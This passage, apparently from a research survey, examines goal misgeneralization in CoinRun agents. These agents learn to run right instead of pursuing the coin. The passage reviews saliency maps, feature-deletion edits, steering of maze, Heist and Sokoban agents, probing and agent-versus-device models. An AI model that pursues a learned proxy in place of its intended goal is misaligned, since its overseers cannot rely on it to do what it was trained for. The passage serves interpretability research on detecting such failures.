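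This is a good test because the researchers knew the right answer in advance and had a control agent. It is also an easy test, because the hints were always in the same place and each one showed the expert's preferred action for that frame. When the researchers blurred that strip, an agent that had come to rely on the hints would lose the information it needed.

Someone could apply the same method to the actor in CoinRun, with an agent trained on moved coins as the control. Blurring a coin that is off its usual path should change the control agent's scores. The test is whether it also changes the ordinary agent's scores. The formula would need one small correction, subtracting the average score from each list first, because a change shared by all nine actions has no effect on behaviour.

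### Why a habit doesn't show up on a map

Such maps could show that the actor ignores the coin, but they would have trouble showing what it follows instead. Suppose the actor's preference for right over left has two parts,

$$z_{\text{right}} - z_{\text{left}} = b + h(x),$$

where $b$ is a constant and $h(x)$ depends on the image. A large positive $b$ is a habit of moving right. Its gradient with respect to every pixel is zero, and blurring part of the image leaves it unchanged. Integrated gradients miss it as well, because they divide up the difference between the output for the image and the output at the starting point. The constant is in both outputs and cancels. All of these methods can display only $h(x)$.

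In the most extreme case, Cobbe and colleagues trained a policy with its observations masked out, and it still got the coin about half the time. Nothing in the game image affected its choices, so a saliency map would be blank, even though the policy's behaviour shows an obvious preference for certain moves.

A capable CoinRun agent has to see gaps, enemies and buzzsaws to survive, so a map of the actor should highlight them. An agent looking for the coin or the end wall has to avoid the same hazards, and for most of a level neither the coin nor the end wall is in view. Agents with any of the three goals could therefore produce much the same map.

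Even at the end of the level, a highlighted wall wouldn't show whether the actor treats it as a destination or an obstacle. An actor that heads for the wall should respond when it appears, but so should one that just keeps going right, because it has to jump over walls in its way. Ramanauskas and Şimşek credit *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, by Atrey and colleagues, with showing that saliency maps aren't enough to explain an agent's behaviour and that counterfactual experiments are needed. Here that would mean changing the wall and recording which action becomes more likely.

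A habit of moving right could also depend partly on the image. If the actor tends to keep moving in its current direction, it might read that direction from the velocity squares or from the way the character faces. Blurring these cues would change its scores, and a map could highlight them. But the character's position and speed also matter for judging jumps, so the highlighting wouldn't show that the agent used them to choose a direction.

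*Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft, proposes training a simulator of the game that gradients can flow through, so that an attribution map can trace effects over time through both the agent and its environment. Such a map could connect an early move to its later consequences, which a map of one frame can't do, but it still wouldn't assign a constant preference to any pixel.

One could estimate the constant more directly by averaging $z_{\text{right}} - z_{\text{left}}$ over ordinary frames with open ground ahead and no coin, end wall or hazard in view. A strong preference for right in those frames would support a directional habit. But the agent is nearly always running right in ordinary play, so the frames would also need to include moments when it faces or moves left. Otherwise the average would not separate a fixed preference for right from a tendency to keep going in the same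 direction.

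## Editing features inside the network

Researchers can test whether an agent's behaviour depends on a feature by deleting the feature and letting the agent play. Hilton and his colleagues deleted two features of the Hilton network, and each time the agent began to die from the hazard that the feature was supposed to detect. They reported no such test for the coin. Other researchers have since edited the networks of agents that play maze and puzzle games, and some of those results are relevant to CoinRun.

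### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

Let $v$ be the direction of the feature to delete, one of those that NMF on attributions found in layer 2b, and let $a$ be the 32 activations at one position. The team removed the part of $a$ that lies along $v$ and kept the rest:

$$Pa = a - \frac{v \cdot a}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v, \qquad P = I - \frac{v v^{\top}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}.$$

After this *projection* the response along $v$ is always zero, because $v \cdot Pa = v \cdot a - v \cdot a = 0$.

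The team built the projection into the weights of the next convolutional layer, so they didn't have to change the activations during play. That layer slides a 5 by 5 grid over its input, and each of the 25 cells has a 32 by 32 matrix that turns incoming channels into outgoing ones. Multiplying all 25 matrices by $P$ makes the layer behave as if the feature never responded. This requires no retraining and leaves the other layers unchanged.

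Since each direction had nearly all its weight on one channel, the edit almost amounts to disconnecting that channel from the next layer, which means setting 800 of the layer's 25,600 weights to zero. (A pooling step comes between the two layers, but it handles each channel separately, so it makes little difference here.)

The team made one edit for buzzsaws and another for enemies moving left, and ran each version of the network on 10,000 levels. They also ran the original network on 10,000 levels with invisible buzzsaws. The table gives the percentage of levels the agent failed, by the object that caused the failure.

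| | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature deleted | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature deleted | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Without the buzzsaw feature, the agent died on buzzsaws about 34 times as often, but it dodged enemies as well as before. The second edit was almost as specific. The number of levels in which an enemy moving right killed the agent rose from 12 to 97, but enemies can turn round, so the agent could fail to notice an enemy moving left and then be killed when that enemy came back.

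These results are much stronger evidence for the labels than dataset examples. Even if a direction's top examples all contain buzzsaws, the direction might respond to something else, or later layers might ignore it. Both possibilities are unlikely if deleting the direction makes the agent run into buzzsaws and changes little else.

Deleting these directions changed how the agent played, even though the team had chosen them by their effect on the critic, which doesn't pick the moves. So for these two hazards, the actor and the critic both depend on the same features in layer 2b. This need not be true of the coin. PPO will push the actor to use any buzzsaw detector in the shared layers because an actor that ignores buzzsaws dies, but on ordinary levels an actor loses nothing by ignoring the coin.

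The blindness was only partial. If we count invisible buzzsaws as complete blindness, the edit caused

$$\frac{12.76 - 0.37}{32.20 - 0.37} \approx 39\%$$

of the extra deaths. The team briefly tried repeating the procedure, and got to about 50% before the agent's other abilities suffered. They concluded that the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws. The direction labelled "buzzsaw or platform" is one candidate, although they didn't test it.

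If an edit seems to do nothing, the actor may not use the deleted feature, or it may get the same information by another route. Making the buzzsaws invisible was a good control because it cut off that information by every route at once.

### The missing coin edit

"Understanding RL Vision" reports edits only for buzzsaws and left-moving enemies. No one appears to have published an edit for the coin or the end wall since, in the Hilton network or any other CoinRun agent. The unfinished draft *Saliency as causality* describes swapping the buzzsaw and box directions in a recurrent CoinRun agent. The agent then jumped onto buzzsaws much more often, but the draft gives no statistics.

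It is understandable that Hilton's team didn't edit the coin direction, because they wanted to check their labels and deaths are easy to count. The edit would have been no harder than the others, since the coin was one of the four directions they got from attributions. But the failure rate on ordinary levels would have measured its effect poorly, because an agent that just runs right will touch the coin whether or not it can detect it. Testing the effect requires levels where the coin has been moved, and the team didn't use any.

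The coin direction also carries some information about speed, so deleting it might make the agent miss jumps. An experimenter could avoid this by setting the channel to zero everywhere except in the top left corner of the screen. This would require changing the activations while the agent plays, because the convolutional weights are the same at every position and editing them would affect the whole screen.

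The end wall is harder to target because the agent has to jump over walls throughout a level. Layer 2b has directions for short and long left-facing walls, but an agent that couldn't detect those walls would probably get stuck long before the end. The experimenter could apply the edit only once the end wall is in view and see whether the agent still approaches it in the same way.

### Redirecting a maze agent

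The closest experiment to editing a coin feature comes from a maze game. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of the agents that Langosco and his co-authors had trained to find cheese. The agent's design and training are similar to those of the Langosco CoinRun networks. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 by 5 block of squares in the top right corner. When the cheese can be anywhere, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

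The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. The researchers could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, using three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the split to the cheese in steps, and from the split to the cheese in a straight line. An ideal route-finder would not use the straight-line distance, but that distance seemed to matter even after they controlled for the number of steps, so the agent is apparently drawn to cheese that looks close.

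A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 map. Mini and colleagues looked through them and found 11 that were most active where the cheese was. They tested these by *resampling*, which means replacing the channels' activations with ones recorded in a different maze, the donor. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, a donor with the cheese in the same place should change nothing, and one with the cheese elsewhere should make the agent act as if the cheese were there. Over 200 mazes, resampling changed the agent's most probable move at the fork in 40% of cases when the donor had the cheese elsewhere. It also changed the move in 11% of cases when the donor had the cheese in the same place, so the channels also carry some other information.

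The effect looks weaker by another measure. Resampling from random mazes changed the action probabilities by an average of 1.26% across every free square in 30 mazes, and resampling from mazes with the cheese in the same place changed them by 0.88%. For 11 other channels picked at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively. Mini and colleagues had expected a larger gap, but they note that an average can hide big changes at a few decisive squares. That seems right for a maze, where the agent has little to decide at most squares.

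They then edited the channels by hand. Setting a single activation in one channel to +5.5, out of 32,768 activations in the layer, often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze while it ignored the real cheese. To score such edits over all possible targets, they took the shortest path to each target, with moves $a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}$ from positions $s_0, \dots, s_{t-1}$, and calculated

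$$P_{\text{path}} = \left( \prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i) \right)^{1/t},$$

which is the typical probability of a correct move along the path. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares with the cheese removed, the average was 0.647 for the edit to one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

These scores are not the agent's chances of reaching the target. If every move on a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the agent would follow the path without a mistake only 1.3% of the time, and at 0.695 it would do so 2.6% of the time, although it might still reach the target after a few wrong turns. Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so this network must have other ways of detecting cheese, just as the Hilton network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws. The agent was hardest to steer to targets far from the route to the corner.

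The researchers had less success with the proxy, which was going to the top right corner. They changed each maze so that its open squares reached further into that corner, and recorded how the activations differed from those in the original maze. Adding this difference made the agent more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there. For the cheese, the intended target, they used the difference in activations between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Subtracting this difference made the agent ignore the cheese, often exactly as if someone had hidden it, but adding it had no effect. The corner result is the less encouraging of the two, and it is more relevant to CoinRun, where the proxy is what needs explaining.

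Unlike a CoinRun agent, the maze agent also had to locate its target during training to reach it quickly, because the cheese could be in any free square of the 5 by 5 block. Langosco and his co-authors also trained agents with the cheese in a single corner square or in a 2 by 2 block, which is much closer to CoinRun's fixed coin. Those agents never went for cheese outside the 5 by 5 block. Mini and colleagues edited only the 5 by 5 agent, so it is unclear whether the other two have channels that track the cheese. Repeating the search and the resampling test on the published networks could show whether they do.

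### Keys, locks and a gem

The Cape Town thesis on Heist extended the maze work to an agent with several targets, and it gives a reason to be careful with successful edits. The researcher built a cross-shaped maze without locks and put one object in each arm: the blue, green and red keys and the gem. The agent could have gone to any of them, but it took the blue key first 93% of the time, as its training levels had always required.

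The researcher then added the same number to every activation in one layer. In the last convolutional layer, adding 4.8 made the agent take the green key first in 94% of trials, and subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first in 52%. A uniform shift contains no information about where any key is or what it looks like, but it changed the agent's target more cleanly than Mini and colleagues' method of adding or subtracting the activations for a particular object.

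The thesis attributes this to how the activations change during a level. They are strongly negative in the parts of the maze where the agent still has items to collect, and they rise towards zero as it collects them. In one channel, the average went from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode. Adding a constant may therefore put the network in a state similar to its normal state after the blue key is gone. The researcher acknowledges that it is less clear why subtracting a constant should lead to the red key.

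A second experiment tested the explanation more directly. The researcher set the activations to zero in three arms of the cross, and the agent went to the fourth arm every time. It still avoided the zeroed arms when the objects changed places. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough. Zero is a normal value for these channels, so this experiment is better evidence of how the agent usually chooses than the thesis's edits, which used extreme values.

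If an edit sent a CoinRun agent to moved coins, the uniform shift would be a reason not to conclude that the agent had been representing the coin as a possible goal all along. The edit might work through a mechanism the network never uses in play. The deletions in the Hilton network are less open to this objection, because that network's buzzsaw channel is often at zero in ordinary play, which normally means no buzzsaw is in view.

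If a CoinRun agent stored the coin and the end wall in the same channels, as the Heist agent did with its keys and gem, projecting out one direction would delete both. In the Hilton network, layer 2b has separate directions for coins and walls, so this problem is more likely to arise in later layers.

### Channels that store moves

Buzzsaws, cheese and keys are objects in the image, but the CoinRun agents' proxy seems to be a tendency to move in one direction, so it isn't obvious what an experimenter should look for inside the network. The Sokoban agent described earlier, which Taufeeque and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026, shows that a movement tendency can have an internal form that researchers can find and edit.

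This agent has a memory that carries its activations over from one move to the next. Each of its 96 channels is a map of the board. A channel for "box moves right" is active at the squares from which the agent will later push a box to the right. Twenty channels store future box moves, ten store the agent's own moves, and 29 combine several directions. Taufeeque and colleagues call these 59 the *path channels*.

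To test whether the agent relies on them, the team wiped the channels' stored values at every step and let the network recompute them from the current image alone. This removes earlier plans but keeps whatever the network can work out at once. Wiping the 59 path channels cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels does not fully explain this difference, because wiping 37 of them chosen at random still cut the share by 41.3%.

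In 10,000 situations, the team's edits changed the agent's move as intended 99.7% of the time in the four channels that pass the next move on to the output, 86.3% of the time in the box channels, and 53.2% of the time in the agent channels. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the last figure to situations in which the agent was pushing a box, because the agent channels have no influence then. A correctly labelled channel can therefore fail a test that includes many situations in which the network doesn't use it. Researchers who edit a CoinRun agent's coin feature should likewise score the edit on frames in which going for the coin and continuing right require different moves.

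The weights between the path channels are even more relevant to CoinRun. They extend a planned path one square at a time, and the weights for continuing straight are larger than those for turning, so the agent prefers to go straight until something is in the way. When two routes are equally good, the channels for different directions suppress one another, and in one example a slightly stronger weight for "down" than for "right" breaks the tie.

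These two kinds of tendency, continuing in the current direction and having a fixed preference for one direction over another, could also explain the CoinRun agents' behaviour. A saliency map would have trouble showing either, but Taufeeque and colleagues found both by reading the weights. They also multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, which let an agent trained only on boards of 10 by 10 squares solve a 40 by 40 level. Four other networks, trained separately, had the same kinds of weights.

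A CoinRun agent probably has nothing as elaborate as the Sokoban network's plan. In Sokoban, a single wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps, and the network has a memory to store the plan. The Hilton and Langosco networks have no memory, and running right takes no planning. A fixed preference for right in these networks could be as simple as a difference between the constants that the last layer adds to the nine action scores, plus anything the earlier layers contribute regardless of the image.

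One could make a rough check on the Hilton network without new training by setting layer 2b's activations to zero, the same input that gives the critic's baseline $F(0)$, and reading off the actor's scores. This would show whether the actor gives right a higher score than left when it receives no information from layer 2b. Such an input may never occur in play, so the result would only be suggestive.

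### Following a habit through training

If the tendency to run right is hard to find in a finished network, it may be easier to find as it forms during training. *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar tendency forming in a much simpler game, where a mouse moves up, down, left or right on an open 11-by-11 grid to find cheese. In 40% of the training levels the cheese is in the top left corner, and in the rest it can be anywhere.

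Training typically went through three phases. At first the agent followed a directional proxy, moving up or left with equal probability whatever the image showed. Then it followed a location proxy, heading for the top left corner and passing through the cheese if it lay on the way. Finally it pursued the intended target, going straight to the cheese.

Elliott and colleagues used the *local learning coefficient* to find out which layers were involved in each phase. It measures how complex a solution is by how much performance suffers when the weights change slightly, so a layer whose weights can vary freely without harm adds little complexity. In the first phase, nearly all the complexity was in the last two layers. The convolutional layers began to dominate in the second phase, once the agent was using the image. If running right in CoinRun also began as a habit that didn't depend on the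 image, the last layers would be a sensible place to start looking for it, although it could have spread or changed later in training.

A *susceptibility* measures how a layer's complexity would respond to a small change in the training levels. Let $h$ be the extra share of levels that begin from a starting position $s$, and let $\lambda_C$ be the complexity of layer $C$. Then, apart from a constant factor,

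$$\chi_C(s) \approx \left. \frac{d\lambda_C}{dh} \right|_{h=0}.$$

A positive value means that the layer would become more complex if the agent met that position more often. The researchers can estimate this value from many slightly altered copies of the weights, without retraining the network.

At the beginning of the third phase, the mouse's starting positions split into two groups. Susceptibilities were low for positions to the right of the cheese, below it, or both, from which heading for the corner had already worked, and high for the others. Elliott and colleagues suggest that the network kept a simple routine from the corner-seeking phase for the first group and added a more complex one for the second. The groups then drifted together during the rest of training, although the agent's behaviour hardly changed.

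To check this, the researchers recorded a layer's activations with the cheese on one side of the mouse and again with it on the opposite side. They then edited the activations by adding a growing fraction of the difference until the agent stopped moving towards the cheese. In agents trained on a slightly different mix of levels, the directions with low susceptibility needed a larger fraction, by 0.12 on average at the start of the third phase and 0.25 at the end, so the split does correspond to something in how the network works.

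The experiments give less support to the idea of a leftover routine. Agents were also harder to steer away from cheese to the left of the mouse or above it in cases where the susceptibilities had not singled out those directions. Some agents also skipped the corner-seeking phase. If the difference came from a routine left over from that phase, it should have been smaller in these agents, but by the end of training it was larger, at 0.30 compared with 0.18 in the agents that had gone through the phase. Traces of an earlier proxy may remain in a network that no longer follows it, but these experiments don't establish that they do.

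In one experiment, researchers removed from training a few starting positions that had the cheese right next to the corner and had stood out from the positions around them in the first phase. The share of runs that reached the cheese-seeking phase fell from 91% to 67%. Removing the mirror-image positions at the opposite corner left it at 89%. A small set of levels can therefore strongly affect whether an agent stops pursuing its proxy, which fits the finding that moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels sharply reduces misgeneralization.

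The grid game has no hazards, and the mouse can see all of it at once. The network has no critic, so studying it can't explain why the actor and the critic of a CoinRun agent seem to follow different cues. No one appears to have calculated susceptibilities for a CoinRun agent.

A commenter in an online discussion proposed studying CoinRun more directly by training an agent that runs right, finding the *circuit* responsible (the weights and activations that produce the behaviour), and examining copies of the network saved during training to see how the circuit develops. A variation was to retrain the agent to go for coins and track the change. The suggested tools were path patching, which swaps activations along one route through the network to see whether that route carries an effect, and causal scrubbing, the method behind the resampling test in the maze study.

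The commenter offered this as an off-the-cuff idea. One argument for it was that these agents are much smaller than the language models in which researchers had already traced circuits, which is true. Another was that feature visualization works on image networks, but it produced only clouds of colour in the Hilton network. No one appears to have tried the idea.

The suggested tools would also miss a fixed preference for moving right, which is part of what they are meant to find. Both tools replace activations from one image with activations from another, and a fixed preference is the same for every image, so the swap leaves it unchanged. The saved copies of the network could be used to test for this preference, because the constants in the weights change during training. An experimenter could take the last layer's constants from a copy saved before the agent began to run right, put them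 into the finished network, and check whether the agent still runs right.

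## What it means to represent the coin and not pursue it

"The network represents the coin" can mean *presence* (the activations contain information about the coin), *use* (that information changes an output) or *pursuit* (the agent steers toward coins). Information can be present without affecting any output, and it can affect an output even if the agent never goes out of its way for a coin. The coin feature in the Hilton network is evidence of presence, and of use by the critic on ordinary levels, but not of pursuit.

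### Presence, use and pursuit

The last layer of the Hilton network shows exactly how these can come apart. According to *Understanding RL Vision*, the layer before it has 512 units, which the actor and critic share. Call their activations $h$. The value estimate $V$ and the nine action scores $z_k$ are weighted sums of these activations, plus constants:

$$V = w_V \cdot h + b_V, \qquad z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k .$$

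Suppose adding a coin to an image changes $h$ by $\delta$. If $\delta$ is consistently nonzero, this layer contains information about the coin. The critic uses that information if $w_V \cdot \delta$ is nonzero. The actor uses it if $(w_j - w_k) \cdot \delta$ is nonzero for some pair of actions, since only differences between scores affect the choice of move. Ten sets of weights can respond to at most ten independent directions, and $h$ has 512 dimensions. A coin can therefore change $h$ a lot while affecting only the value estimate, or no output.

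An actor that merely jumps at the sight of yellow uses the coin without pursuing it. If an agent pursues the coin, we should expect it to change its moves to reach the coin when the coin is moved, and to do so for many positions.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses a similar idea to define intention formally and applies the definition to CoinRun. If an agent runs to the end of the level to get the coin, then putting the coin directly in front of it should remove its reason to go on. The usual agent keeps heading for the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its policy. An agent that stopped heading for the end would meet the definition of intending to get the coin.

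This test assumes that the agent and the observer share a causal model of the game, which is doubtful for an agent whose training never separated the coin from the end wall. The coin should also be slightly off the agent's path, because any agent that runs to the right will collect a coin directly in front of it.

### Decoding information and removing it

Researchers usually test whether information is present in a network with a *probing classifier*, or probe. They record the trained network's activations on many inputs, then train a second, smaller model to predict some property of the input from those activations. In CoinRun, a probe might predict whether the coin is to the left or right of the character. The method's main limitation, as Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers*, is that a probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the network uses the information, because the probe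 is trained separately from the network and without regard to its original task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) repeats this warning and adds that activations can contain "leftover" information from earlier processing. *What do your logits know?* (2026) makes the same distinction and examines how much of the information in hidden layers survives into a model's output scores.

A probe can also find information that the network never learned to use. Belinkov describes experiments in which probes extracted a lot of information from networks with random weights. A coin is a yellow shape in a small image, so a probe could probably find it in an untrained CoinRun network too. In another experiment he describes, researchers built training data in which a property had the same value in every example, so learning to detect it wouldn't have helped the network. A probe could still predict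 the property from the network's activations. Similarly, the coin is always beside the end wall in CoinRun training. Even if a probe could tell a moved coin from an ordinary one, this wouldn't show that the network used the difference.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information from a network to test whether the network used it. They trained a linear probe, projected out the directions it relied on, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until a probe could do little better than always guessing the most common answer. They then checked whether the network, a language model called BERT, had become worse at predicting words. The table shows BERT's accuracy when it could see the word it had to predict.

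| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy before | Word accuracy after | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probe could find the start of a phrase fairly well (always guessing the most common answer would have scored 59.3%), but removing this information did no harm. Across all six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much damage removal did.

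The phrase result changed slightly when BERT had to predict a hidden word. Removing information about the start of a phrase lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. A model can therefore use information slightly in one situation and not at all in another. Deleting the coin feature might likewise affect the agent on moved-coin levels even if it had no effect on ordinary ones.

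Hilton's buzzsaw edit amounts to one round of this procedure, with a direction from NMF instead of a probe. Repeating it many times would be harder in CoinRun than in BERT, because layer 2b has only 32 channels at each position. Elazar and colleagues removed 36 directions from BERT to erase information about where a phrase starts.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, question whether the agent represents the coin. They let PPO agents in CoinRun ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Asking for help improved performance, but agents that used their internal state to decide when to ask did so only after making mistakes. Further investigation suggested that the internal state "does not represent the coin at all".

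This seriously challenges any explanation that assumes the agent detects a moved coin. But it concerns different agents from Hilton's, and a finding about one part of a network may not hold for every layer. The late requests for help are also only indirect evidence, because a measure of overall unfamiliarity can miss a small change that a probe trained on labelled coins would find.

### A detector for a coin beside a wall

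The Hilton network's coin feature may not detect coins in general, since a detector that needed both the coin and the wall would have worked equally well in training. The false coin was next to a wall, and moved coins mostly lost their positive attribution. If this reading is right, the agent runs past a moved coin because the feature barely responds to it.

However, layer 2b also has separate wall directions, and the problems Hilton found in the moved-coin analysis mean the attribution could have disappeared for other reasons. The dependence on the wall might arise after layer 2b. In that case, the feature would detect any coin, but the critic would respond to the coin only when there is also a wall.

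At best, this reading explains why the agent doesn't go to the coin, but not why it runs right or continues through a passable wall.

### A cue for the critic

The critic may use the coin as a sign that reward is near while the actor ignores it, much as the two seem to respond differently to the end wall in the Langosco networks. The evidence that the Hilton network uses its coin feature comes from attribution and the false coin, and all of it concerns the critic.

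The coin could have helped train the actor without becoming one of its cues. PPO gives a move more credit if the value estimate rises afterwards. If the estimate rises when a coin comes into view, the credit goes to the move that revealed it, which is nearly always a move to the right. The actor chose that move from an image with no coin in it, so the actor can learn to go right without learning to look for a coin. This is an inference from how PPO works, and no one has tested it in CoinRun.

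The Hilton network's actor and critic share hazard detectors, but the actor needs those to survive, so the critic could still use a coin detector that the actor doesn't. This explanation fits the Langosco networks less well, because a visible coin made no significant difference to their critic's average value estimate.

### A pull too weak to change the path

The actor might respond to coins but have a much stronger tendency to go right. Suppose that $z_{\text{right}} - z_{\text{left}}$ is normally 4, which makes "right" about 55 times as likely as "left". If a coin behind the character lowers the difference to 3, "right" is still about 20 times as likely. The agent would press "left" almost three times as often as before, but a person watching would see it run past the coin as usual.

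Armstrong and colleagues' agent was slightly better than a scripted policy at collecting moved coins. This is the best behavioural evidence for a weak pull toward the coin, though the agent's skill at avoiding hazards may explain the difference. DeepMind's agent earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or invisible, which suggests that the coin had little or no pull on it.

The episode in which Armstrong's agent keeps jumping against the end wall, with a coin in view behind the agent, is harder to interpret. If the agent's main goal were to reach the wall, it would already have done so, and even a weak pull toward the coin should then send it back. A constant preference for moving right would persist at the wall and could still outweigh that pull. The episode is therefore stronger evidence against a weak pull combined with a goal of reaching the wall than against a weak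 pull combined with a preference for moving right.

A coin slightly above the agent's path would be a more sensitive test than a coin behind it. The agent can jump for the higher coin and keep going right, so even a small effect on the score for jumping could change whether it gets the coin.

### Information that nothing uses

The phrase boundaries in BERT show that a network can contain easily decodable information that it doesn't use for its task. PPO also puts no direct pressure on a network to remove harmless information from its activations. The coin detector might be a by-product of colour and shape detectors that serve other purposes. In the Hilton network, the channel that responds to coins also responds to the agent's speed, which could explain why training would keep the channel even if no output used its response to coins.

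Still, that network probably makes some use of its information about the coin, since there is evidence that its critic uses the feature. The actor may not use the information, but that possibility is already part of the critic-cue reading.

Unused information about the coin is more plausible in the Langosco networks, where neither the critic's averages nor the agent's usual path suggests much use of the coin. But no one has identified a coin feature in those networks, so we would first have to show that they represent the coin.

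### A habit without a goal

On the last reading, the actor tends to move right and has learned to deal with obstacles, and "its goal is to go right" is only how we describe the result. The passable-wall test supports this reading, and so does the success of the policy that Cobbe and colleagues trained without showing it the game.

*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, an online post about how training selects goals, mentions "always travel to the right" as another rule that fits the training levels. This rule differs from going to the end of the level if the agent doesn't start at the left edge or if the end isn't on the right. The post guesses, without reporting experiments, that training is more likely to find a simple policy because such a policy fixes fewer of the network's parameters, so more parameter settings produce it.

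We can explain what the agent does as a habit, without mentioning the coin, so several explanations of the coin feature remain possible. This also raises the question of what we gain by saying that such an agent has a goal.

### When "goal" is a useful description

Koch and colleagues borrow the weak sense of "goal" from Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The alternative is the *physical stance*, which means predicting behaviour from the system's construction and the laws of physics. Both can apply to the same system, and the choice depends on which makes prediction easier.

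*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses some of Dennett's examples. Saying that a stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't help to predict the curve of its fall. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it's cold" and "keep the room at this temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo is at the other extreme. It is purely reactive and can play at a high level without searching ahead, but "it wants to win" is a far simpler description than a list of its weights. By this standard, a CoinRun agent could have a goal even if it only reacts to the current image.

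Orseau and colleagues turned the two stances into competing statistical models. A *device* is a rule that maps inputs to actions. An *agent* has something it is trying to reach and usually takes a best action for reaching it. Each model is a weighted mixture of many devices or many agents. With equal starting odds, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a system is an agent from its observed actions $\tau$:

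$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)} .$$

In their grid world, a triangle moves among walls and four balloons, its possible goals. When the triangle went straight to one balloon, the agent model explained the path better, with $-\ln p$ of 11.3 against 18.2 for the device model (lower is better). These scores favour "agent" by over 900 to 1. When the triangle turned each time it met a wall, the device model scored better, with 20.1 against 45.6. The rule "turn right when there is a wall in front" predicts that path well without any goal, even one such as "wants to avoid walls". "Keep right and jump over obstacles" is the same kind of rule.

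The 2022 revision by Koch and colleagues uses this comparison to define goal misgeneralization. When an agent gets low reward in a new environment, the failure is one of goals if the agent model explains its behaviour better than the other model does, and one of capability otherwise. The team tested the definition on a 20 by 20 grid.

| Behaviour on the grid | $-\ln p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\ln p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of "agent" |
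|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random from an unfamiliar start, unless it meets its old route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The definition sorts these cases correctly, but the team constructed the paths to match the four descriptions instead of taking them from trained networks. They did not do the calculation for CoinRun. They acknowledge that it quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that choosing a useful prior over objectives is generally hard.

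The prior matters a lot for a habit of moving right. Imagine a character that moves right 20 times along an open corridor, with one possible goal ahead of it and three behind. With Orseau and colleagues' formulas for their grid, the agent model gives these moves a probability of

$$\frac{1}{4} \cdot \frac{1}{21} = \frac{1}{84}.$$

The device model gives them

$$\frac{3!\;20!}{23!} = \frac{1}{1771}.$$

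The formulas therefore favour "agent" by about 21 to 1, although the character has only repeated one move. A prior that gave extra weight to very short rules, such as "always go right", could reverse the result. Orseau and colleagues discuss such priors and say that the answer depends on the observer. Even if someone managed the calculation for CoinRun, a result of "agent" would mean only that, under the chosen priors, assuming a goal predicted the behaviour better. The behaviour could still be a habit.

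### A proxy made of moves

The 2021 version of the paper calls "move right" in CoinRun an *action-space proxy* and contrasts it with the coin, which an agent could identify from a simple feature of the image. This matters for anyone looking inside the network, because such a proxy describes what the agent does and need not correspond to any object on the screen.

The same paper describes an agent whose proxy does seem to be an object. In Keys and Chests, a maze game, the agent gets a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. This suggests the agent responds to the look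 of a key, so searching its object detectors would have a good chance of finding its proxy.

The same search could easily go wrong in CoinRun. The 16 labels for layer 2b include a coin and several walls but not "go right", because the method labels directions by what they respond to in the image. Someone looking for the agent's goal in this list might choose the coin, which is the intended target and has positive attribution to the value estimate. The entry closest to the proxy is "agent or enemy moving right", but that describes what is on the screen, not which action the actor prefers. If the proxy is a regularity in the agent's actions, we should look for it in how the network turns features into action scores, including any constant preference for particular actions.

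The remark is a hypothesis about why training favours this proxy, and it doesn't show how the network implements the proxy. Koch and colleagues also apply the term to the maze agent that goes to the top right corner, but it fits that agent less well. Reaching that corner often takes moves to the left or down, so the agent needs more than a preference for two actions.

### What each reading predicts

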